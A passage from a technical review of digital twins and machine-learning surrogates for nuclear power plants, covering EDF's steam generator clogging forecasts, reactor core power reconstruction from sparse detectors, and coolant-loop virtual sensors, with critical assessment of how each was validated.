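EDF has the most developed twin project for steam generators, called JNGV after the French for "steam generator digital twin". *Pronostic hybride à l'aide de codes de simulation et de modèles statistiques* (Jaber, 2026), a doctoral thesis prepared at EDF, describes the company as the only major organisation developing twins specifically for this component. Researchers elsewhere have built fast surrogate models of the flow inside steam generators. These could become parts of a twin, but they were trained on simulations and have no link to a plant.

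### How the plates clog

In the EDF generators that Jaber studied, secondary water rises past about 6,000 U-shaped tubes and through four-lobed openings in the plates that support them. Magnetite, an iron oxide that forms when the steel pipes of the secondary circuit corrode, accounts for about 90 per cent of the clogging in these openings. EDF's model includes only the magnetite.

The model includes two ways for magnetite to settle. Where the rising water squeezes into an opening, the stream pulls away from the wall and leaves a pocket of recirculating water, in which solid particles collect. Engineers call this the *vena contracta* mechanism. The mass of particles that it deposits per unit of area and time is

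Φ = a_v k_v (ρ_p − ρ_ℓ) U² d² Γ / μ,

where ρ_p and ρ_ℓ are the densities of the particles and the water, U is the upward speed of the flow, d the particle diameter, Γ the concentration of particles and μ the viscosity of the water. The factor k_v depends on the shape of the opening and grows as the opening narrows, so existing deposits speed up further deposition. The factor a_v has no independent physical value. EDF's engineers choose it to make the model fit plant data.

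In the other mechanism, flashing, some of the water suddenly turns to steam as it passes through the opening, leaving its dissolved magnetite in the remaining liquid. Once the liquid can hold no more, magnetite precipitates and cements the deposit. Magnetite's solubility depends on pH, so operators can partly control clogging by adjusting the chemistry of the secondary water.

A fitted formula converts the volume of deposit V into a clogging rate, the percentage of the opening that is blocked:

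clogging rate = α (1 − e^(−βV)),

with α near 101.6 and β near 0.0233. Each further unit of deposit therefore adds less to the rate. Twice the volume that blocks half the opening blocks about 75 per cent of it.

Clogging raises the risk of vibration and ruptured tubes, and EDF has had tube leaks at plants with blocked support plates. Clogging also makes the generator respond less well when operators change the plant's power.

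### Why there are so few measurements

According to Jaber, a steam generator typically has at most ten camera inspections over its life. The cameras usually inspect the top plate, which clogs the most. That is the right plate to inspect for planning maintenance, but the model's results for the lower plates remain largely unchecked.

Other sources of data on clogging are weak. The plant's instruments show little sign of it until it is severe. Engineers can also probe the deposits by using a coil to induce eddy currents in the metal of the tubes, but EDF has yet to validate that method. EDF and France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, have studied clogging in a test loop called COLENTEC. But Jaber and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that no controlled experiment has measured the parameters of EDF's model, because clogging is slow and depends heavily on how each plant operates.

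Chemical cleaning removes part of the deposit, but it is expensive and the solvents can harm the environment. EDF distinguishes a stronger "curative" treatment from a milder "preventive" one. The twin is meant to estimate when a generator will next need cleaning.

### The clogging code

EDF's simulation chain, THYC-Puffer-DEPO, consists of three programs. THYC calculates the steady flow of water and steam through the generator. Puffer calculates how much magnetite the water can dissolve at each point, given its chemistry. DEPO then calculates how the magnetite moves through the generator and how much of it builds up as deposits.

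The chain simulates the generator's whole life in steps, and a full run takes five hours. THYC recalculates the flow whenever clogging has grown by more than 30 per cent since its last calculation, because the deposits change the resistance to flow. Puffer runs again when the water chemistry changes. When the generator is cleaned, the chain lowers the clogging rate by an amount that depends on the type of treatment.

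EDF's experts identified seven uncertain inputs, all in DEPO: a_v, the particle diameter, the initial concentration of particles, the porosity of two kinds of deposit, and the coefficients α and β. The researchers treat the inputs to THYC and Puffer as exactly known, so the stated uncertainty excludes errors in the flow and solubility calculations, except flow errors that come from the feedback of clogging on the flow.

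In *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*, the EDF team ran the chain 1,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, which took about a week on a computing cluster. Particle diameter, particle concentration and a_v caused most of the variation in clogging at the top plate. Particles of intermediate size produced the worst clogging, although the deposition formula alone gives the most deposition for the largest particles. The formula describes a single opening and seems to be a poor guide to clogging in a whole generator.

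Clogging was also slower in the runs with more alkaline water, which agrees with what EDF sees in its plants. This supports the code, but only on the direction of the effect. At high pH, the porosity of the deposit became much more important. The team suggests that alkaline water makes the particles pack more tightly, an idea that would need a laboratory test.

### Surrogates for the code

The team trained a polynomial chaos surrogate on 750 of the 1,000 runs and tested it on the other 250. It predicts clogging at 75 dates, with an average Q² of at least 0.98 over those dates. A Q² of 0.98 means a typical error of about 14 per cent of the standard deviation of the test histories. Accuracy fell at later dates, in the high-pH period, which matters because a forecast depends on the end of the curve. The surrogate also produced false spikes around cleanings, where the clogging rate drops abruptly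 and smooth polynomials fit badly.

For the work on combining data, Jaber and colleagues used Gaussian processes instead. Their first had an average Q² of about 0.9, which means a typical error of about 32 per cent of the standard deviation, more than twice that of the polynomial surrogate. It did much worse near the cleanings. To address this, they treated each period between cleanings separately, then averaged twelve Gaussian processes trained only at the dates with plant data. Jaber's thesis adds error bands by conformal prediction, which sets their width from the surrogate's errors on runs not used to train it.

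### ESTICOL: clogging from routine tests

ESTICOL is a regression tool that estimates steam generator clogging on dates without a camera inspection. It uses records of EP-RGL4, a standard two-hour test that checks the calibration of the control rods and makes the reactor's power change in a characteristic pattern. A heat-balance measurement, which operators make at least monthly, serves as a reference. Clogging increases the resistance to flow in the steam generator, and ESTICOL's developers assume that this detectably changes the test signals.

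For each camera inspection, the tool takes the nearest such test from the preceding year and extracts a number X from its signals. It then fits a straight line,

clogging rate = aX + b,

and applies the line to all the other tests. The fit gives each inspection a weight proportional to e^(t²), where t is its date, so recent inspections count more. How much more depends on the unit of time. If t runs from 0 to 1, the newest inspection counts 2.7 times as much as the oldest. If t is in years, the newest would swamp all the rest, and the line would rest on one or two observations.

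Predictions of held-out inspections were satisfactory for some generators, especially those with a steady operating history, and poor for others. Jaber attributes the poor predictions to sparse and noisy inspections. ESTICOL is cheap and uses data that EDF already collects, but its estimates need to be checked for each generator. EDF's companion tool, PREVICOL, extrapolates future clogging with a linear regression and is limited by the same shortage of data.

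### Updating the forecast

The twin combines the code with the camera and ESTICOL data in two stages. Jaber and colleagues describe the first, the Bayesian update of the code's inputs, in detail. They first treat every value within an input's range as equally likely, and rank the inputs by their influence on clogging on the dates for which there are data. They then take the most influential input, hold the other six at nominal values, and use Markov chain Monte Carlo to find which values of that input agree with the data. If the data have changed the input's distribution enough, they keep the new distribution and repeat the process, stopping when the data provide no further information about the inputs.

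The update does not need to know how noisy each source is. For two sources with m₁ and m₂ data points, the probability of an input value θ is proportional to

1 / (D₁(θ)^m₁ × D₂(θ)^m₂),

where D₁ and D₂ are the overall distances between the simulated clogging and each set of data. With eight camera inspections, a value of θ that halves the distance to the camera data becomes 2⁸, or 256, times as probable. If ESTICOL supplied 40 points, halving the distance to those would make θ about a trillion times as probable.

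A large set of ESTICOL estimates could outweigh the camera inspections, which EDF considers its most reliable source. The formula treats the error in each point as independent, but ESTICOL's points for a generator all come from the same fitted line. If that line is too high, the points will tend to be too high together. The developers also fitted the line to the camera inspections, so the update counts the same inspections twice. Both problems tend to make the result look more certain than it is.

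Fixing the other six inputs has a similar effect. Suppose clogging were the sum of two equally uncertain inputs, and an inspection measured that sum exactly. Either input could still be high if the other were low, so updating both together would reduce the standard deviation of each by only about 30 per cent. If we instead fixed one at its nominal value, the other would appear to be known exactly. Jaber and colleagues tried averaging over the fixed inputs, found that this blurred the result too much, and left the problem for later work.

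They applied the method to three periods of one generator's operation: before the curative cleaning, between the curative and preventive cleanings, and after the preventive cleaning. All three took about 45 minutes in total on an ordinary computer. The data clearly changed the distributions of four inputs: a_v, particle diameter, particle concentration and the porosity of the clogging deposit. Jaber (2026) counts five such inputs in the thesis defence slides, *Hybrid prognostics using simulation codes and statistical models*.

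The best-fitting a_v was different in each period and fell after each cleaning. Jaber and colleagues interpret this as the method capturing a real slowdown in deposition. They may be right, but the code treats a_v as constant within each run. If it has to change after every cleaning, it is probably compensating for something the code omits, such as a lasting effect of the solvents. The current value can be used to forecast up to the next cleaning, but forecasting further would require a value that nobody can yet estimate from data.

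The 2025 preprint ends with the Bayesian update. The 2026 paper by Jaber and colleagues adds the ensemble Kalman smoother, which, unlike the update, relies on assumed noise variances. The distribution of remaining useful life narrowed after each stage, and its mean shifted. The papers show the narrowing in graphs but do not quantify it.

A narrower forecast is useful to maintenance planners only if it is also accurate. The updated histories lie closer to the data, but some improvement was guaranteed because the researchers used the same data for the update. The method also assumes that the code's equations are right and that only its inputs are uncertain. If the equations are wrong, the update can produce a narrow range of input values that fit past data by compensating for the error but give wrong forecasts.

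Jaber and colleagues describe integrating this offline framework into EDF's twin platform as a possible next step, followed by extending it to all the generators that clog. The defence slides also list a need for experiments designed to validate the code and for validation procedures that a regulator could accept. The method EDF's researchers have published has therefore been demonstrated on real plant data but is not yet in routine use.

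### Flow in a helical coil generator

Some small modular reactors use a more compact steam generator, in which the tubes are coiled and the primary water flows across the outside. This flow determines the pressure drop and heat transfer, and it can shake the tubes until they wear or break. Lee and colleagues built surrogates for the flow in SMART, a South Korean reactor design, aiming to make detailed flow simulation fast enough for a twin.

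The training data came from ten-second, two-dimensional simulations of flow in a bundle of 12-millimetre tubes. The simulations left out heat transfer and used the density and viscosity of water at about room temperature. Primary water in a pressurised reactor is at around 300 °C and roughly a tenth as viscous, so flow at the same speed in a real generator would be considerably more turbulent.

Each surrogate takes the initial flow field and predicts the next 100 snapshots, spaced 0.1 seconds apart. In the version that reproduced the vortices best, an autoencoder compresses the 28,877 values in each field to 256 numbers, and a DeepONet predicts how these numbers change. The other three versions are a similar model with a convolutional autoencoder, which works on a regular grid, and two Fourier neural operators.

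All four models predicted the pressure drop across the bundle well. At 0.4 metres per second, inside the training range, mean errors ranged from 0.85 per cent for the standard Fourier operator to 1.93 per cent for the convolutional version. At 0.7 metres per second, just outside the training range, they ranged from 1.92 per cent for the convolutional version to 4.24 per cent for the worst model. Errors over the whole pressure field were much larger. The DeepONet that predicted vortices best had a relative L2 error in pressure of 0.148 at the lower speed and 0.267 at the higher one.

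Lee and colleagues also compared the signals using dynamic time warping, which shifts and stretches them in time to allow for vortices that are slightly out of step. At 0.4 metres per second, the best DeepONet scored 4.83 and the standard Fourier operator 6.00, where lower is better. This supports the claim that the DeepONet had learned the shape of the oscillations, but it is weak evidence about the forces on the tubes. A vibration analysis would need the strength of the oscillation, and the researchers rescaled every signal to the same spread before comparing them, which removes any error in that strength.

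The more detailed models also showed signs of overfitting. Their error on the training runs kept falling while their error on the validation runs levelled off, and Lee and colleagues conclude that they need more simulations. Training took about six hours on one graphics processor. Lee and colleagues don't report how much faster the surrogates run than the original simulation, although speed is the main reason for building them.

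Lee and colleagues cite an earlier model of a conventional U-tube generator, by He and colleagues (2022), that ran about 10,000 times faster than the flow simulation. It combined proper orthogonal decomposition with a neural network. Its largest errors were 0.03 °C in temperature and 0.1 in void fraction, the share of the volume that is steam. The temperature error is negligible, but the void fraction error is a tenth of the full scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Cho and colleagues (2026) modelled the SMART coils using more detailed turbulence simulations and a network that forecasts step by step. Their flow was irregular, and so harder to model than the regular vortices in Lee and colleagues' data.

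### Simulations and cameras as tests

The helical coil surrogates and EDF's polynomial surrogate were both tested against unseen runs of the simulations used to train them. EDF's test was broader, with 250 runs spread across seven inputs, while Lee and colleagues tested their helical coil surrogates at two inlet speeds. Neither test used measurements, and Lee and colleagues used none at any stage, so it is not yet known how well their surrogates would describe a real generator.

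EDF's project uses nearly all of its measurements for fitting. Only ESTICOL was tested by predicting camera inspections not used to fit it, and the results were mixed. EDF could test the full forecast the same way with data it already holds. Its engineers could withhold a generator's latest inspection from both ESTICOL and the update, forecast the clogging at that date, and count how often the observed value falls within the predicted range. One generator would supply only a few such comparisons, but French reactors have three or four steam generators each, and clogging affects many of the country's 900- and 1,300-megawatt units.

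## What has been built for reactor cores?

Detectors monitor a reactor core continuously, while a steam generator may go years between inspections. But a core can change within seconds, and the detectors cover only a few places in it. Research on core twins therefore concentrates on estimating the state of the whole core from a few signals, fast enough to be useful. Researchers trained most of the models on simulated cores and have tested few of them against measurements from a real one.

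### What a core twin has to supply

A core twin's main output is a three-dimensional map of power. Power at any point depends on the amount of fissile material there and on the neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons pass through each square centimetre per second. The twin also has to estimate fuel temperature, the build-up of neutron-absorbing fission products ("poisons") and k_eff.

Plants measure little of the core's state directly. *Artificial neural network reconstructs core power distribution* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes their usual instruments, which are neutron detectors inside and outside the core and thermocouples where coolant enters or leaves the fuel assemblies. No instrument reads k_eff, so operators infer it from changes in the neutron signal. Fuel temperature matters because hotter uranium absorbs more neutrons, which slows the reaction, but the thermocouples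 are in the coolant, not the fuel.

The most important poison, xenon-135, is just as hard to observe. Most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of nearly seven hours, so the amount of xenon depends on the core's power over roughly the past day. When power drops, xenon can keep building up for hours because the iodine continues to decay while there are fewer neutrons to destroy the xenon.

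Staff at research reactors can measure the flux more directly by irradiating wires in the core and then measuring the radioactivity along each wire. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) uses such measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African reactor, to look for unusual flux profiles. The method works without labelled examples of anomalies because none exist for these measurements. The data are available only after the irradiation, which is too late for a twin that has to follow the core in real time.

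### Rebuilding the power map from detectors

Conventional methods for water-cooled reactors need about 100 sensors in the core, according to *Advanced Controls* (Vilim, Wang and Ponciroli, 2024). Conditions inside many advanced reactors are too harsh for that many sensors, and microreactors are too small to fit them. *Reactor Power Synthesis Studies FY24 Updates and Findings* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025) keeps to a conventional approach, using weighting functions to infer power from simulated sensor readings. It also examines how much sensors outside the core add.

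Vilim and colleagues, at Argonne National Laboratory, are working with Purdue University on a method that would rely mainly on sensors outside the core. It uses the Kirchhoff–Helmholtz equation, which gives a field inside a region from its values and slopes at the boundary. Ponciroli (2025), in *On the Well-Posedness of Green's Function Reconstruction via the Kirchhoff-Helmholtz Equation*, derives a version for neutrons that all have the same energy. It has the form

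φ(x) = ∫_core G(x, y) Q(y) dy + ∫_boundary D [ G ∂φ/∂n − φ ∂G/∂n ] dS.

Here φ is the flux, Q the net source of neutrons, D the diffusion coefficient and ∂φ/∂n the slope of the flux across the boundary. G, the Green's function, is the flux at x produced by a unit source at y. G has an exact formula for simple shapes but not for a core made of fuel, water and graphite, so the Argonne team plans to represent it with the weights of a convolutional neural network. Ordinary detectors don't measure the slope, so the method also needs a dedicated sensor for the neutron current.

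The method is attractive because G depends on the reactor's materials and not on the source. Vilim and colleagues expect this to avoid both interpolation within a huge data set and the risks of extrapolation. They are partly right, because the method can accommodate the change in Q when a control rod moves, though Q depends on the flux that the method is trying to find. Ponciroli extends the mathematics to this case. But the materials also change as fuel burns up and xenon accumulates, so a G that was accurate for fresh fuel would gradually become inaccurate.

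Ponciroli's paper proves that training data can determine G uniquely, but the proof does not establish how accurate the reconstruction would be with noisy detectors. The paper also reports simulations of Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, in which the flux in the graphite reflector around the core is about 40 per cent of the flux at the centre, falling to about 30 per cent at the reflector's outer surface. Detectors there would have a strong signal, but PUR-1 has only 16 fuel assemblies. In a power reactor several metres across, few neutrons from the centre reach the outside, so external detectors respond mainly to the outermost assemblies.

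The project has used measurements only to check its simulations. The team irradiated gold foils at ten heights in each of six ports, measured the radioactive gold that formed, and calculated the flux from it. Two simulation codes agreed with the results to within one error bar. The ports are in the reflector, so this is good evidence that the codes are accurate around the edge of the core, but weaker evidence that they are accurate in the fuel. As of November 2024, the team had not yet developed the reconstruction algorithm and planned to begin with a two-dimensional test case.

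Another approach combines sources of information according to their reliability. In *Constructing a probability digital twin for reactor core* (2023), Li, Cai and colleagues join a reduced-order model to a Bayesian network, which links quantities so that new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. They found that detectors inside the core gave better results than those outside, and that using both was best. The reduced-order model can substitute for direct measurements where there are none.

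External detectors may add little precision while the internal ones are working. Suppose the internal detectors give an assembly's power with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the external ones with 6 per cent, and the errors are independent. Combining them reduces the standard deviation only to 1.9 per cent. The external detectors would matter much more if an internal one failed.

Sensors in a reactor core can fail or shift, which is a concern for these methods. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Comprehensive Deep Learning–Based Approach to Field Reconstruction in Reactor Cores* for sparse sensors that can move, because ageing and coolant flow can make a core vibrate. Small reactors pose another difficulty because they have fewer measurement points than power stations, although their power is more unevenly distributed (*Research on a Data-Driven Fast Calculation Method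 for Power Distribution*, 2025).

### Faster calculations of flux and power

Other groups use control rod positions as input instead of detector readings. *RAPID Enabled Physics-Based Neural Networks for Predicting 3-D Fission Distributions* (2026) presents a surrogate model of a TRIGA research reactor at the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI) in Slovenia. The data came from RAPID, a fast physics code, so the errors are differences from a simulation. The network has two hidden layers of 4,400 neurons each. It predicted more than 99 per cent of the values in the ordinary fuel elements to within 0.5 per cent. In the fuel followers, which are sections of fuel attached to the control rods, it predicted about 98 per cent of the values only to within 10 per cent.

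*Neural Operator Surrogates for Two-Dimensional Neutron Flux Estimation* (2026) describes work at an earlier stage. The neutrons come from a fixed source rather than a chain reaction, so the problem is closer to radiation shielding than to an operating core. The most accurate model received the result of a single sweep of the conventional solver as an extra input. It was trained and tested on simulations, and the paper stresses that it remains limited to its training distribution and doesn't replace the solver.

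Oktavian, Nistor and colleagues, in *Integrating core physics and machine learning for improved parameter prediction*, also use machine learning for only part of the prediction. Their model corrects a quick, approximate calculation of a boiling water reactor's k_eff and power distribution to bring it closer to a slower, more accurate one. This is a sensible use of machine learning because the approximate physics already supplies most of the answer. However, they still judge the model's accuracy against another simulation.

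Speed matters most in control, where a computer may have to try many possible actions before it chooses one. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) describes a surrogate for a pressurised water reactor that runs 100 to 500 times faster than the solver it replaces. It divides the core into six layers and helps to choose a sequence of 144 control settings. One goal is to limit swings in the axial offset,

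AO = (P_top − P_bottom) / (P_top + P_bottom),

where P_top and P_bottom are the powers in the two halves of the core. Small feedforward and recurrent networks failed because they missed the core's long-term behaviour, and the errors misled the search for good settings. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, managed with only a short history as input. Again the data were simulated. Six layers are enough to show that too much power is at the bottom of the core, but not to show which fuel rod is hottest.

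### Predicting where the power will settle

Daniell and colleagues tested their power-prediction network on real transients that operators logged at the Missouri University of Science and Technology's reactor in 2013 and 2014. The test therefore went beyond comparing a surrogate model with the simulation code it approximates, although most of the network's training data came from a formula.

The network first assigns the final power to one of five bands, with upper limits of 90, 900, 9,000, 90,000 and 200,000 watts, then uses that result to predict a single value. Daniell and colleagues report an accuracy of 96 per cent for the first stage and 92 per cent for the second.

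The first figure is surprisingly high, because rod heights should give little help in telling the lowest power bands apart. A reactor can hold steady at any power, and at low power the fuel hardly warms, so the rods rest at nearly the same heights at 50 watts as at 500. The network may have learned the operators' habits, or it may have benefited from training on altered copies of its test cases. Testing it on logs from a later year would help determine which.

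The second figure is hard to interpret because the network uses the logarithm of the power. An error of 0.01 on its scale, where full power is 1, is an error of about 13 per cent in watts.

### Three sensors outside a molten salt core

In a molten salt fast reactor the fuel is dissolved in the coolant, so the core has no solid structure to hold instruments. Shallow recurrent decoders suit this problem because they reconstruct whole fields from the recent history of a few sensors. Riva, Introini and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply them to a reactor, in *Robust State Estimation from Partial Out-Core Measurements with Shallow Recurrent Decoder*. They simulated 25 seconds of an accident in which the fuel pump fails and the reactor doesn't shut down. The decoder reconstructed 20 fields, including temperature and velocity, from three simulated sensors in the reflector that measured fast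 neutron flux with 5 per cent noise.

The simulation took about ten hours of processor time, while training a decoder took about a minute. Riva and colleagues could therefore train 30 decoders with different sensor positions and average their outputs. The errors in the neutron fluxes were about as large as the measurement noise, and velocity was the hardest field to reconstruct. The training and test moments all came from the same simulated accident, so the decoders were filling gaps in an event that was largely covered by their training data.

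Their follow-up, *Towards Efficient Parametric State Estimation in Circulating Fuel Reactors* (Riva, Introini and colleagues, 2025), is a harder test. The team simulated the pump failure 21 times, varying how quickly the pump slowed down, and used 15 runs for training, three for validation and three for testing. Each run took about eight hours on five processors, whereas a trained decoder gives an estimate in seconds. With 1 per cent noise, the average error was 0.4 per cent for the total flux, 1.3 per cent for temperature and up to 2.5 per cent for the other fields.

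Getting these results from three sensors is impressive, but it is easier than it looks because every run starts from the same steady state and only the pump's slowing time varies. The decoder therefore only has to work out that time and the time since the failure, which together determine the whole state of the core. The fast flux also falls steadily throughout the accident, which Riva and colleagues think makes each moment easy to identify. With simulated sensors that drifted with the salt instead, the error in the total flux rose to 2–4 per cent, probably because a drifting sensor can pass the same place more than once.

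A pump, a heat exchanger and the salt's composition could all change at the same time in a real core. The simulation also covers a thin wedge of the reactor and assumes the rest is identical, so it can't represent a fault on only one side. No reactor of this type exists to supply measurements.

### The same decoder on a real reactor

In *Constrained Sensing and Reliable State Estimation with Shallow Recurrent Decoders*, Riva, Introini and colleagues (2025) then tested the method on data from a working reactor, the 250-kilowatt TRIGA at Pavia, Italy. They trained decoders on a simulation of the coolant heating up as the reactor goes from zero to full power. The test data were temperatures recorded in 2016 by eight thermometers in each of two channels, Hole 3 and Hole 9. They fed the decoders the readings from one channel and used those from the other to check the estimates.

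The headline result is an average error of 1.52 °C, compared with 1.85 °C for the simulation alone. The individual results are less encouraging.

| Error against measurements (°C) | Simulation alone | Decoder using Hole 3 | Decoder using Hole 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole 3, average | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.76 |
| Hole 9, average | 2.16 | 1.87 | 1.03 |
| Hole 3, second-highest thermometer | 1.87 | 2.32 | 3.95 |
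| Hole 3, highest thermometer | 1.81 | 2.23 | 3.87 |

The average error of 1.52 °C includes the channels that supplied the readings. In the channels held back as a check, the decoders' average error was 1.81 °C, only slightly below the simulation's 1.86 °C. With readings from Hole 9, the decoders more than doubled the error near the top of Hole 3.

Riva and colleagues trace the problem to the simulation, which leaves out the pool above the core. Cool water from the pool flows back into the top of the channels. Most thermometers read higher than the simulation, so the decoder raised its temperatures everywhere, including at the top of Hole 3, where the real water was cooler than simulated. The decoder could scale the whole temperature pattern up or down but couldn't add a flow that was missing from its training data. Riva and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend setting some sensors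 aside during operation to check the estimates.

### Fuel rods

Fuel-performance codes calculate how a fuel rod's temperature, shape and internal pressure change over its life. A core contains tens of thousands of rods, so faster surrogates for these codes are useful. *Practical Applications of Gaussian Process with Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2022), an early example, applies Gaussian processes to accident-tolerant fuel, which is designed to survive a loss of cooling for longer than ordinary fuel.

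*Toward Developing Machine-Learning-Aided Tools for the Thermomechanical Monitoring of Nuclear Reactor Components* (2025) addresses the shortage of sensors instead. Its convolutional network reconstructs the temperatures inside a pressurised water reactor's fuel rod from four measurements on the outside of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. Like Argonne's approach, it works inwards from a boundary. Power reactors don't normally have thermometers on their cladding, so for now the method would suit specially instrumented test rods better than a whole core.

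### Why peak power matters more than the average error

The hottest part of the core limits its power. If a fuel rod produces too much heat, the pellets inside can melt, or a film of steam can form around the cladding and stop the water from cooling it. Engineers track this with the power peaking factor,

F = highest local power / average power.

Researchers have long used neural networks to analyze reactor cores. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) cites earlier work that used neural networks to estimate the peaking factor of a VVER-1000, a Russian-designed power reactor.

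A surrogate with a small average error can still have a large error in F. For example, a surrogate might be wrong by 0.4 per cent in 9,950 cells of a 10,000-cell map and by 20 per cent in the other 50. Its average error is 0.5 per cent, and its root mean square error is only 1.5 per cent. But if one of those 50 cells is the hottest in the core, with a true power of 2.6 times the average, and the surrogate's figure is 20 per cent too low, it gives 2.08. The core then appears to be well within a limit of 2.5 that it actually exceeds.

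Errors at a peak also tend to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. Reduced-order models discard fine detail, and neural networks fit smooth variation first, so both are likely to flatten a narrow peak.

Large errors are likely near control rods, where the flux drops steeply beside the absorber. The drop moves with the rod, so a surrogate that puts the tip slightly too high or too low can be badly wrong in the cells around it. This probably explains the poorer results for the JSI reactor's fuel followers, which move with the rods. Inserting rods from the top also pushes power towards the bottom of the core and can move the power peak, so a surrogate that is accurate at a few rod positions may still miss the worst one.

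The flux is low at the edges of the core, so a small absolute error there becomes a large relative one. Purdue's flux surrogate, for example, differed from simulation by 3.62 per cent on average, but Theos and colleagues found larger relative errors where the flux was small. Such errors hardly affect the peak, but they matter for a twin that uses detectors outside the core, because it must compare its predictions with measurements in these regions. Training on the logarithm of the flux can help. In *Neural Operator Surrogates for Two-Dimensional Neutron Flux Estimation*, it made predictions about 2.7 times more accurate in regions that few neutrons reached, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

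A large local error does not affect the peaking factor if the peak is elsewhere. In the JSI study, the error in the peaking factor ranged from −0.39 to 0.91 per cent, although the errors in the followers were much larger. That is reassuring for this reactor, at least relative to the RAPID code, and the peaking-factor error is more useful to an operator than an average error over the whole core. In slides presented at the Collège de France (2026), Helin Gong expresses the goal as the probability that the safety margin is positive, given the measurements. Calculating that probability requires estimating the error at the hottest point, wherever it is.

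## What has been built for coolant loops and heat transfer?

A power map shows how much heat each fuel rod produces, but the rod's temperature also depends on how well the coolant carries that heat away. Laboratories have studied this without nuclear fuel for more than 60 years by boiling water in electrically heated tubes, so researchers can test some machine-learning models of heat transfer against thousands of measurements. Models of the flow around a whole loop have much less experimental support.

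### How codes follow the coolant

A system code divides a loop into tens or hundreds of sections and calculates one average pressure, temperature and flow for each. It balances mass, momentum and energy between neighbouring sections, and calculates friction and heat transfer with formulas fitted to experiments. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the inside of a pipe into thousands or millions of small cells. It can show water swirling behind a bend, which a system code averages out, but it takes much longer to run. Subchannel codes have a level of detail between the two and calculate the flow in each gap between fuel rods.

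Steady flow at full power is the easy case. Transients such as a loss of flow, in which the pumps stop while the fuel is still producing heat, are much harder. For a simple loop, the momentum balance is

I dW/dt = Δp_pump + Δp_buoyancy − K W²,

where W is the mass flow, I represents the inertia of the water and K is the loop's resistance. If the pump pressure vanished at once and buoyancy were negligible, the flow would fall from its initial value W₀ as

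W = W₀ / (1 + t/τ), with τ = I / (K W₀).

The flow would halve after a time τ. If power stayed constant, the temperature rise across the core would double in that time, because each kilogram of water would carry twice the heat.

Once the pumps have stopped, the loop depends on natural circulation, in which hot water rises from the core and cooler water sinks elsewhere. The buoyancy is proportional to the temperature rise, which is proportional to the power divided by the flow rate W. This buoyancy balances the friction loss, K W², so the flow varies with the cube root of the power, and cutting the power to an eighth only halves the flow. Because the driving pressures are small, modest errors in temperature or friction can change the result a great deal.

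Even steady calculations can fail at low flow. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, used the subchannel code CTF to simulate 4,935 experiments with bundles of heated rods. CTF failed to reach a solution in about a quarter of the cases with a flow below 500 kilograms per square metre per second, and in hardly any others. At low flow, buoyancy and expanding steam push water sideways between the channels and sometimes backwards, which makes the equations hard to solve.

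Surrogates that forecast step by step accumulate errors during a transient. Lee and colleagues describe a hybrid method, RePIT, that switches back to CFD whenever the error reaches a threshold. This limits the error, but each switch takes time, and the time available for computation is shortest in a fast transient.

### A virtual sensor for the hot leg

A virtual sensor is software that estimates a quantity where no instrument measures it. *Virtual Sensing-Enabled Digital Twin Framework for Real-Time Monitoring of Nuclear Systems* (Hossain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for the hot leg of the AP1000, a pressurised water reactor. The hot leg carries water from the reactor vessel to the steam generator, and turbulence at its bend can wear and fatigue the metal.

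The model is a DeepONet. Its branch network takes the average water speed at the inlet, and its trunk network takes the position of a point in the pipe. It predicts the pressure, velocity and turbulence energy at 11,340 points on the pipe's central plane. Adding three layers, one for each quantity, roughly halved the errors in velocity and turbulence energy.

All the data came from 5,000 steady-state CFD runs, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The paper's introduction mentions experimental validation, but the results compare the network only with simulations. The simulated pipe was 25 millimetres wide, while the real one is 787. At the same flow speed, the smaller width alone makes the Reynolds number, which largely determines how turbulent a flow is, about 31 times lower than in the real pipe.

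The average relative L2 error was 2.0 per cent for pressure, 5.1 per cent for velocity and 10.3 per cent for turbulence energy. In the worst test cases the errors were about twice as large. The network made a prediction in 0.135 seconds, about 1,480 times faster than a CFD run, which took 200 seconds on the same computer.

The pressure error is probably larger than it looks, because the scores appear to refer to values that the researchers had rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the original scale, which runs from −231 to 133, the typical pressure error is about 6. Many of the pressures are near −50 or 50, so an error of 6 is more than a tenth of their size.

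The test was also easy. Only the inlet speed varied, from 0.63 to 0.83 metres per second, and the training runs were on average 0.00005 metres per second apart. If the simulated flow changes smoothly with speed, copying the nearest training run would be almost exact and would beat the network. Hossain and colleagues found that training on 70 per cent of the data instead of 90 per cent made almost no difference. This probably means that most of the runs were redundant, though they take it as a sign of robustness.

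Hossain and colleagues suggest that rising turbulence near the bend could warn operators of growing stress on the pipe. But their network's only input is inlet speed, so it always returns the same flow field for the same speed. If the pipe wall eroded or a deposit formed while the inlet speed stayed constant, the estimated turbulence wouldn't change. The errors in velocity and pressure are also largest near the bend, where a warning would be most useful. To detect damage, the model would need readings from further along the pipe and training runs that included damaged pipes.

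### Fluctuating flow and whole loops

Other groups have relaxed some of these restrictions. Lee and colleagues summarise a 2025 model by Cheng and colleagues that predicts heat transfer in a pipe while the flow fluctuates. It represents the changing input with a Fourier basis, a set of regular waves, in the general form

w(t) = w₀ + Σ [ aₖ cos(kωt) + bₖ sin(kωt) ].

A few coefficients aₖ and bₖ can then describe a history of repeating fluctuations. The model also uses Bayesian methods to estimate how reliable each prediction is. The basis suits a pulsating flow but not a loss of flow, because a pump that runs down doesn't repeat its motion. A short series of waves would describe the initial drop poorly and would eventually show the flow rising again.

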